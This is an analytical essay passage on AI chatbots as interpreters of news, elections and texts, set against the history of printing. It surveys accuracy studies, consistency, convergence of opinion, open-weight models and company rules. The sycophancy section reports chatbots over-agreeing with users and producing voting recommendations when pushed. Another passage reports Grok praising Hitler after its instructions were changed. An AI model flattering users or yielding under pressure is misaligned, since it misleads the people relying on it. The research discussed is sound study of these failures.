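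David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that before a local school board election he uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates matched him most closely. Many voters would not have watched the video. Their position is similar to that of people who heard Luther's pamphlets read aloud in a tavern, few of whom had ever been able to consult a theologian.

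### How an answer reaches the user

A company first trains a large language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of texts. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely next time. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists Google Patents, Wikipedia and *The New York Times* among the largest sources in the data for two earlier models, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. True statements are often likely outputs because many texts repeat them, but this stage of training does not check whether a sentence is true.

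The company then adjusts the model's behavior by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of different answers. The Argument says that companies use this training to steer models towards mainstream expert opinion and away from fringe positions. The company also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Users seldom see these instructions, just as most of Luther's readers could not see that he had added "alone" to Romans 3:28.

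Many systems also search the web and give the text of the pages they find to the model, which uses it to write an answer, usually with links. This helps with facts that change, such as voting deadlines, but the model can still rely on a poor page or misreport what a page says. The same question can produce different answers because the system normally chooses each word partly at random from the more likely options.

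The user therefore reads an interpretation first and often never opens the source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18 percent produced an AI summary, typically 67 words long. When a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

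The summary may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed summaries for 53 percent of searches with ten or more words but only 8 percent of searches with one or two, and people who type a full question may want something different from people who type the name of a shop. Pew also identified which searches produced summaries by rerunning them in April, and some results may have changed by then. Even without a summary, people clicked on no result in 85 percent of visits, so ignoring sources is not a new habit. But The Argument reports a similar pattern in a study from January and February 2026, in which the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54 to 72 percent when a summary appeared.

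In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Readers of Luther's New Testament at least had Paul's words on the same page as Luther's note about them.

### How often the answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the web-search chatbot Perplexity. The assistants misrepresented the news 45 percent of the time, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

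That figure covers more than false statements. Library Learning Space reports that 31 percent of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they wanted more control over how AI companies use their work, but it is easy to check whether a quotation has the wrong source.

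This second round of research followed a BBC study in February 2025 and found some improvement. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the tests on a rolling basis. The British fact-checker Full Fact began similar tests in February 2026, putting neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published each fact-check. It found multiple errors. For example, one model described a fake council poster as official.

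Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers also tested chatbots on voting. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Anthropic's Claude and two AI features in Google Search. The researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked all seven products in the same words. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. They used a sample from October to measure errors about voting procedures.

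About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. In one case, Claude gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A voter who trusted them could have lost the chance to vote.

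OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. According to McQue, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. The published summary lists the products but not the model versions, so readers can't tell from it whether a newer version would have done better.

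In a third test, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The table shows how much the results depend on the questions and on what the researchers counted as a fault.

| Test | Published | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | October 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
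| EBU and BBC, news | October 2025 | Major inaccuracy | 20% |
| Forum AI, election questions | May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting procedures | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting procedures | October 2026 | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions | October 2026 | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

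The error rates would be even higher if they counted omissions, which can occur in otherwise accurate answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In a test by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website, the best place to check an answer, less than half the time.

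These figures are not error rates for chatbots in general, because the researchers chose elections and current events, where facts change quickly and mistakes matter. Chatbots presumably make fewer mistakes on questions about long division or the plot of *Hamlet*. The figures also lack a human comparison, because nobody asked election clerks, newspapers or well-informed neighbours the same questions.

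### Chatbots compared with human fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. They compared the chatbots' verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with the ratings of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time.

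Wack and Warren cite revised figures, with 1,555,275 requests and a sample of 188 posts. In these, the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. The gap between these two rates is less than two percentage points, down from nearly ten before the revision.

The 57.9 percent figure measures Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers, not its accuracy. The three fact-checkers often disagreed, so they cannot all have been right, and a chatbot could match them fairly well while sharing their mistakes. Many of the posts were about politics, where a claim can be partly true or depend on a definition. The revised result suggests that, on posts where even experts found the truth hard to establish, Grok was about as close to a typical fact-checker as another fact-checker would have been.

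Grok and Perplexity also disagreed with each other. They gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated, and for 13.6 percent of them, one rated a claim true and the other false.

### Printed errors and chatbot errors

Robert Barker's 1631 Bible left the "not" out of "Thou shalt not commit adultery." The error was easy to deal with because it was the same throughout the edition. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one user in private, so there is no shared text to check for errors.

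People who question AI systems in private can still get very similar answers. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) took 15 questions about bird flu from public discussions online and asked each one repeatedly, in its original wording and in five rephrased versions. Both models gave highly consistent answers, although the wording made some difference. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions about computer security, ten times each. Depending on the model, between 89.6 and 97.4 percent of the questions received consistent answers. In one exception, Claude 4.7 gave two contradictory explanations of what a secure web connection guarantees, and both scored highly for quality.

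*ConsistencyAI* (2025) tested whether models give different facts to people from different demographic groups. Answers varied more between groups than when the same person asked repeatedly. The differences were mostly in emphasis, and many models kept mentioning the same people, places and organisations.

A model can give the same wrong answer consistently. Suppose it gives a misleading answer to 5.9 percent of voting questions. If its errors were random each time, a voter who asked the same question twice would get two misleading answers only about 0.35 percent of the time (0.059 × 0.059), and contradictory answers would often reveal the mistake. If the model always made the same mistakes on the same questions, the voter would be misled twice in 5.9 percent of cases, and asking again would not help. The high consistency in these studies suggests that many errors do repeat in this way. Such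 an error may be nearly as uniform as Barker's misprint, but there is no public copy in which others can find it.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) recommends checking an important judgment with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. For voting deadlines, checking the official website would be quicker.

Some errors vary from one user to the next. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a video of a destroyed airport received more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified it as AI-generated. Grok's replies differed, and some wrongly placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran (Al-Monitor, 2025). Researchers could compare the replies because people had asked in public. If they had asked in private, each might have come away believing the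 airport was in a different place.

A company can also introduce a fault for all its users at once. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to treat opinions from the media as biased. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and the company reversed many of the changes, according to The Argument. Earlier that year, someone had changed Grok's instructions on another sensitive subject. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the news agency AFP that she was especially concerned about Grok's answers after it received "instructions to provide pre-authorised answers" (Dawn, 2025).

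The same central control lets a company correct errors quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). People across the United States could use the new source in several languages without buying a new edition. A 1638 Cambridge misprint in Acts was still appearing in some Bibles more than forty years later.

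But fixing an AI system doesn't help people who have already acted on its old answers. At an error rate of 5.9 percent, a million voting questions would produce 59,000 potentially misleading answers, and the people who received them would have no reason to ask again. A court could order Barker to correct his unsold copies, and historians can still examine surviving Bibles from the edition. But once a company replaces a model, outsiders may be unable to reproduce its mistakes, and the best remaining record may be the saved conversations of people who never noticed the errors.

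### Flattery and false beliefs

Unlike a printed book, whose text stays the same even for readers who disagree with it, a chatbot can adapt its answer to what the user seems to believe. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user "sycophancy". Training is a plausible cause, because people who rate answers may prefer those that support their opinions. The EBU and BBC list sycophancy among the faults of news assistants, as a form of oversensitivity to how users word their questions.

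In the voting study, the wording of a question changed which sources the chatbots cited. When researchers asked about hostile claims against Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, while local news rose to 31 percent and partisan outlets to 8.3 percent. This does not prove that the answers endorsed the claims, since a local newspaper may be the best place to find out whether an accusation is true. Persistence can also change an answer. Bot Mutiny reports that in a separate test by the American broadcaster NPR, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed.

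Grok's verdicts are some evidence that it doesn't always tell users what they want to hear. People who ask whether a post is true often doubt it, so a chatbot that just agreed with them would usually call the post false. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok called 51.4 percent of the posts true, counting only clear verdicts. But a short public question reveals little about what the user wants to hear, far less than an hour spent explaining a theory to a chatbot.

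Chatbots can also correct people. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed some participants AI fact-checks, which made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

An earlier experiment had a less encouraging result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that fact-checks from a popular model of the time could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The two results are compatible if people tend to believe the chatbot whether or not it is right. Suppose a correct verdict moves someone's belief towards the truth by an amount *d*, a wrong one moves it away by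 the same amount, and a share *a* of the verdicts are correct:

average gain in accuracy = *a* × *d* − (1 − *a*) × *d* = (2*a* − 1) × *d*

If 95 percent of the chatbot's verdicts are correct, the average gain is 0.9*d*. At 70 percent it is 0.4*d*, and below 50 percent people would do better without the chatbot.

Both experiments tested reactions to fact-checks, which people can read in a few seconds. A conversation could persuade people more, because they can raise an objection and get a reply. Rand says the models persuade because they offer "facts or factual claims" and are "just good clear explainers". Those abilities would help a chatbot talk someone out of a false belief, but they could also make a false claim more convincing.

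## Whether AI disperses or concentrates interpretation

A chatbot that explains things well can change one person's mind, but its effect on a society depends on whether a billion users receive many different explanations or much the same one. Writers have used the history of printing to argue for both outcomes. Some expect AI to break up authority, as they think the press did, while others expect it to restore the influence of experts. They are partly talking about different things, because a technology can give everyone access to an interpreter while a few companies decide how that interpreter works.

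### A warning from the English Civil War

In his 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond compares AI to glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. A society could respond by changing its norms, adapting its buildings and clothing, or creating a state strong enough to police the glasses. Hammond thinks the press gave England a similar shock. Cheap printing showed people how differently their neighbours thought and helped religious dissenters find one another, which led to war and the execution of the king.

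Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but Parliament restored licensing that year. The collapse came in 1641. The correct date helps his argument in one respect, since a collapse in 1643 could not have helped start a war that began in 1642. Even so, the king's troubles over money and Scotland came first. Hammond also treats the *Oxford Gazette* of the 1660s as the birth of English journalism. It was an official government paper, published after licensing had returned, so it is a better example of recovered control than of dissent.

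Hammond thinks AI could concentrate power as well as scatter it. In his view, liberal democracy could give way either to a surveillance state or to the collapse of existing institutions, and a surveillance state becomes more likely if harmful uses of AI spread faster than defences. English history gives this some support, because the Parliament that abolished the king's press courts restored licensing within two years. But his examples are mostly about what people could do with AI, such as spying on each other or making weapons, and less about whose interpretations people would believe.

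### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They argue that a large model is a way of using information that other people have accumulated, and they class it with writing and print, but also with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. Print gives readers access to what others have written. A market price compresses information, so a baker can respond to the price of flour without knowing anything about the harvest. A large model combines these functions by summarising and rearranging more text than anyone could read.

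Compression loses detail, however. Farrell and colleagues point out that central banks reduced the financial system to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crash of 2008. Similarly, a model that works well on average is most accurate about what is common in its training data and least accurate about what is rare. *AI as Social Technology*, a newer Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, adds that a model may give no sign when its training data covers a subject poorly. A chatbot could explain the Catholic and Lutheran views of the Lord's Supper correctly and then misdescribe those of a small Anabaptist group just as confidently.

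Farrell and colleagues leave open whether large models will make culture more uniform or more divided. The models' bias towards the common case pushes towards uniformity, but designers could also set up several models with different perspectives to debate one another. The history of print supports this caution, since the same German presses issued Luther's attacks on the papacy and, within a decade, catechisms that gave everyone in a territory the same answers. Farrell and colleagues also say that people had to work to establish editors, peer review and libel law. Lutheran rulers needed three to five decades to build their school systems. The article's claim that AI was still very far from human powers of discovery has dated quickly, but the comparison with print does not depend on it.

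### The case for concentration

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes between media that make people's views of reality diverge and media that make them converge. He puts the printing press in the first group because, as Eisenstein argued, it let readers compare conflicting texts. American network television belongs in the second, since in the mid-1960s nine in ten sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts.

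Matthews expects language models to act more like the networks. Companies train them on similar texts, and a model treats users much the same until they give it context. After an immigration officer shot and killed the driver Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok, which Elon Musk's company built, answered that she had not, and this displeased many conservatives on the site. Matthews does not assume that agreement is always healthy. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South.

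In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising" force that returns influence to experts. He argues that this is partly because AI companies hope to profit from selling expert-level answers and face legal and reputational risks if the answers are false, in passages quoted by the columnist Chris Roper in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) adds that the companies' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accuracy. Williams also thinks chatbots can address a sceptic's particular doubts without condescension. But he calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of the models, according to the news site Hvylya.

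Jerusalem Demsas, writing in The Argument in May 2026, calls AI a centralising technology. Only the largest companies and states can afford to train the best models, and the researchers who train them come from a pool of a few thousand who move between the same firms. She also thinks the usual story about printing is one-sided, and cites the historian James Simpson, who argues that print helped standardise language and made it easier for authorities to watch what people wrote.

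In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to reduce the authority of experts. He begins with Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment and answered a critic by saying, "I'm a doctor and a scientist." Someone with a chatbot can now ask what other scientists found. Preachers in 1503 had to prepare for a similar challenge from listeners who had read another translation at home. Page and Williams could both be right if individual experts find it harder to silence questions while the common view of their profession reaches more people.

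### Which claims about print hold up

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch groups the printing press with TikTok as a medium that amplified voices outside the elite (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, replies that ordinary people had no more access to a press than to an early mainframe computer. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross on the printing press and GPT*, the investor Daniel Gross calls the language model a kind of "anti-book" because it condenses ideas that books spread.

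| Writer | Claim about print | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matthews | It made beliefs diverge | True of Germany after 1517, but printed German Bibles had sold for fifty years without an open split |
| Demsas | It also standardised and centralised | Luther's German gave printers a usable standard, and catechisms spread official doctrine |
| Burn-Murdoch | It let people outside the elite publish | A journeyman furrier was the main author of the Twelve Articles, but authors still needed a willing printer |
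| From Arse to Elbow | States soon controlled it, and cheap print took a century to arrive in quantity | Closer to the truth for England than for Germany, where some 6.6 million pamphlets appeared from 1520 to 1526 |
| Gross | Books spread ideas, while language models condense them | Printers also sold condensed doctrine, in the form of catechisms |

Early printers worked in many cities and freely copied one another, whereas only a few companies make the leading AI models. The case that AI concentrates interpretation is therefore stronger than a comparison with the press alone would suggest.

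### Burn-Murdoch's test

Burn-Murdoch also tested whether chatbots moderate people's opinions. UnHerd describes his method in an article attacking it. He used language models to play the part of users, gave half of them beliefs drawn from survey data, and had them discuss politics with the leading chatbots. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. He then combined each simulated user's starting position, *u*, with the chatbot's response, *c*:

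new position = 0.8*u* + 0.2*c*

On average, every chatbot moved users away from the extremes. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left, and Grok towards the centre-right. Burn-Murdoch reports that this remained true when the chatbots knew a user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

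Some of the convergence comes from the formula. Suppose that 0 is the far left, 10 is the far right, a chatbot gives everyone an answer of 6, and each user moves a fifth of the way toward it. A user at 9 moves to 8.4 and a user at 1 moves to 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 6.4, or by 20 percent. It would shrink by the same amount if the answer were 10. In this model, any uniform answer brings people closer together, whether it is moderate, extreme, true or false. If the chatbot partly agreed with each user, answering 8 to the first and 4 to the second, the gap would shrink by only 10 percent.

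The 20 percent weight is the weakest part of the test. According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in which researchers instructed models to persuade people, which is not what an ordinary chatbot does. UnHerd also objects that nobody has shown that a model simulating a user changes its position as a person would. Because of these objections, the test can't predict how far public opinion will move. They do less to weaken his finding that the chatbots' own responses were relatively moderate.

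What counts as moderate is also disputed. *From Arse to Elbow* says that the survey data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the position labelled far left was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the "extreme" was away from an ordinary party position.

Better evidence comes from Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Before Sweden's election that autumn, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. They collected just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, task and issue, and compared them with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The study did not test whether the texts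 persuaded anyone.

### When the common answer is wrong

Convergence on expert opinion is useful only if the experts are right. Williams accepts that they sometimes are not, and that a loss of diversity could be dangerous. The witch trials are an extreme example of experts being wrong, because the *Malleus* had learned and papal backing when it reached judges.

Chatbots may also favour whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers presented the same trade-off as a new policy, support fell to about 34 percent. The chatbots' advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind. If the result holds more widely, anyone arguing against an established practice will start at a disadvantage.

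Owners can push the common answer in the direction they prefer. Demsas thinks this is difficult because the training texts are largely liberal, and she cites analyses in which Grok still scored as left-leaning after Musk's changes. But Burn-Murdoch and the Chalmers researchers both found that Grok stood apart from its rivals, so an owner's efforts may have more effect than she thinks. Roper objects that people have merely exchanged media owners for AI owners. He notes that Google has tested replacing publishers' headlines with its own.

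Outsiders can also influence answers by supplying the pages that chatbots search. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the ratings company NewsGuard checked 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Of these, 81 (48.2 percent) cited a partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard benefits from findings like this because it sells labels for news sources, but anyone can check what a chatbot cited.

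Users can also ask for the best argument on any side. Demsas considers this the main objection to her view. She replies that millions of people can receive different arguments while a few companies still control production, and that early printers also issued conflicting books while gatekeepers oversaw them. Her reply addresses who has power over the technology, but not what people will end up believing. Two neighbours who each ask for the strongest case for their own opinion could end up further apart. Matthews has a related doubt about chatbots that support a user's delusions. He suspects this affects a minority of people after very long conversations, but admits it may be more common than he thinks.

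The effects could also be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. The paper expresses more concern that governments with control over AI will build their own narratives into it. Reformation history also gives some reason for caution about persuasion, since pamphlets worked alongside preachers and friends. But the prediction concerns politics, where many people already have firm opinions. Someone who ignores a chatbot's view of immigration may still accept what it says about a symptom or a verse of scripture.

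### Open-weight models as a counterweight

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its maker can't stop others from retraining a copy to give different answers, just as Luther couldn't stop printers in other towns from reprinting his sermons.

The choice of such models is growing. Moonshot, a Chinese company, made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public on 4 November 2026. A month later it led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to the Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.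 Coding scores are a poor guide to how well a model explains a contract or a psalm, but at that price many organisations could afford to run their own model.

Releasing a model's weights gives other people more control over the finished model than over its training. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). People who download Kimi can retrain it, but they start with a model trained on data Moonshot chose.

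Training also needs scarce chips. In November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses access to those chips completely. Henry Farrell and Abe Newman call this kind of pressure "weaponized interdependence". Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, gives the example of American power over the SWIFT banking system.

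More models don't always produce more interpretations, either. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, yet in Burn-Murdoch's test its effect was similar in size and direction to GPT's and Gemini's. Kelsey Piper of The Argument asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models the same 15 questions and found similar liberal values across models and languages. Fifteen questions can't cover every subject a government might want to control, but the results suggest that similar training can lead rival companies' models to give similar answers. Competition pushed some German printers towards new religious books, but so far the clearest sign of a similar effect among chatbots is Grok.

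Open weights also make mistakes harder to correct. xAI could change Grok's instructions within days, whereas nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model. Hammond regards open-source models as an essential check on monopoly, but he warns that releasing dangerous capabilities before defences are ready could hasten the surveillance state that open-source supporters fear.

### The companies' rules

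AI companies publish some of the rules their models are supposed to follow. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. Within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

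Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution improved their behaviour. Training them on cases like those in a test raised their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Swedish pastors had a similar problem with parishioners who could recite a catechism without understanding it. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the published rules do not reliably describe what a model will do.

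These documents resemble the Augsburg Confession in being public standards that people can compare with an interpreter's words. Their writers can also revise them, as Melanchthon reworded the confession in 1540. But the confession stated a position on disputed doctrine, such as the presence of Christ's body in the Lord's Supper, while the Model Spec is mainly about how a model should treat people and their requests. The confession also acquired legal force in the Empire, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its rules.

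The documents instruct the interpreter. Users do not have to learn them, as they would a catechism for the public. The closest parallel is the Roman Catechism of 1566, a handbook for parish priests.

In *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) compare technology companies with the church that tried Galileo. They find that both have highly centralised gatekeeping, appeal to lofty principles and exclude marginal voices. Their description of a church that suppressed the vernacular is too sweeping, since Catholic theologians published their own German Bibles. They acknowledge that companies cannot excommunicate anyone. The Inquisition could also punish people for what they read at home, while an AI company mostly controls what its own product tells them.

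AI companies write their rules under political pressure. The Argument quotes a White House order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which warns that building social agendas into models can distort their output. A government that buys AI systems can influence their answers without writing the rules itself.

### Inspection and appeal

Outsiders can read the published rules and test a chatbot's answers, as the Chalmers researchers did. Such tests can reveal a political slant, but outsiders usually need access to the company's records to tell whether it comes from the training texts, the ratings people gave to sample answers or a hidden system prompt.

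Outside auditors might get that access. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary. Their stated subject is safety, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without checking how its chatbot explains tax law or Paul's letters.

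The Saxon inspectors of the 1520s worked for the elector, not for the pastors they examined. AI companies will hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client. Access to the evidence can also be limited. The independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgment.

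Torkestani and Mansouri propose an international registry of models that would include a log of each version of a company's policies. Researchers could then find out which rules applied when a chatbot gave a disputed answer, even if the company had since replaced them. The log would also make it harder for a company to change its policies unnoticed, though it would not reproduce the old model.

Ordinary users who think a chatbot has misread a text can only argue with it, complain to the company or consult someone else. The White House commitments, as reported, do not give them an independent body to rule on a misread contract or verse. Under the Peace of Augsburg, people who rejected their prince's church could sell their property and leave. Changing chatbots is far easier, but if both were trained on much the same texts, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.
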